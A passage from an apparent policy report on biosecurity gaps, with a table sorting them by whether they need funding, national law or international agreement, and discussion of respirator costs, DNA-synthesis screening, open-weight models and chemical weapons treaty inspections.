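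### What needs money, a law or a treaty

Some of the gaps remain because nobody has paid to close them. Others are legal, and money alone would do little.

| Gap | Main need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The main public sewage-sequencing network covers about 4% of Americans | Money | The method works, and more sites would extend it |
| Thousands of reported software flaws have no patch | Money | Maintainers need people to check and fix them |
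| No laboratory trial has tested AI with trained people | Money | Researchers already know how to run one |
| Private laboratories and DNA buyers escape federal rules | National law | Those rules are conditions on federal funding |
| AI companies and DNA suppliers risk lawsuits if they share suspicions | National law | No law protects such reports in biology |
| Developers abroad can publish dangerous open-weight models | Agreement between states | A download crosses any border |
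| DNA sellers in some countries need not screen | Agreement between states | A buyer can order from abroad |
| Some governments shelter hackers | Agreement between states | Foreign police have to make the arrest |
| States can hide biological weapons work | Agreement between states | The treaty has no inspectors |

Some gaps could be fairly cheap to close. If 50 million essential workers each needed a $30 reusable respirator, the total cost would be $1.5 billion, about one and a half times what Congress gave the national stockpile in 2024, and the respirators would last for years. But Congress might not fund them. The Republic of Agora (2026) points out that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, and that none has been fully funded or carried out.

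National laws could also cover some of the problems that seem to need a treaty. For example, the United States could require foreign DNA sellers to follow its rules if they want American customers. This approach is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer who gives a model away may have no American sales to lose.

The Pandora Report's *Biotech's Next Chapter* (2026) covers a standoff over American funding at the latest conference of the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons treaty. The organisation has inspectors, which the biological weapons treaty lacks, so a funding shortage would weaken one of the few existing international checks.

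An agreement on DNA screening looks easier to reach than one on weapons inspections. The Pandora Report notes new global screening guidelines from EBRC, an engineering-biology research consortium, which governments can use as a starting text. A government can adopt the guidelines without opening its military laboratories to a rival, and it can test compliance by placing harmless trial orders with sellers. China matters most because it has many sellers and no national screening rules. It also has a reason to agree, since a contagious agent made with DNA from a careless seller could reach Chinese cities as easily as American ones.
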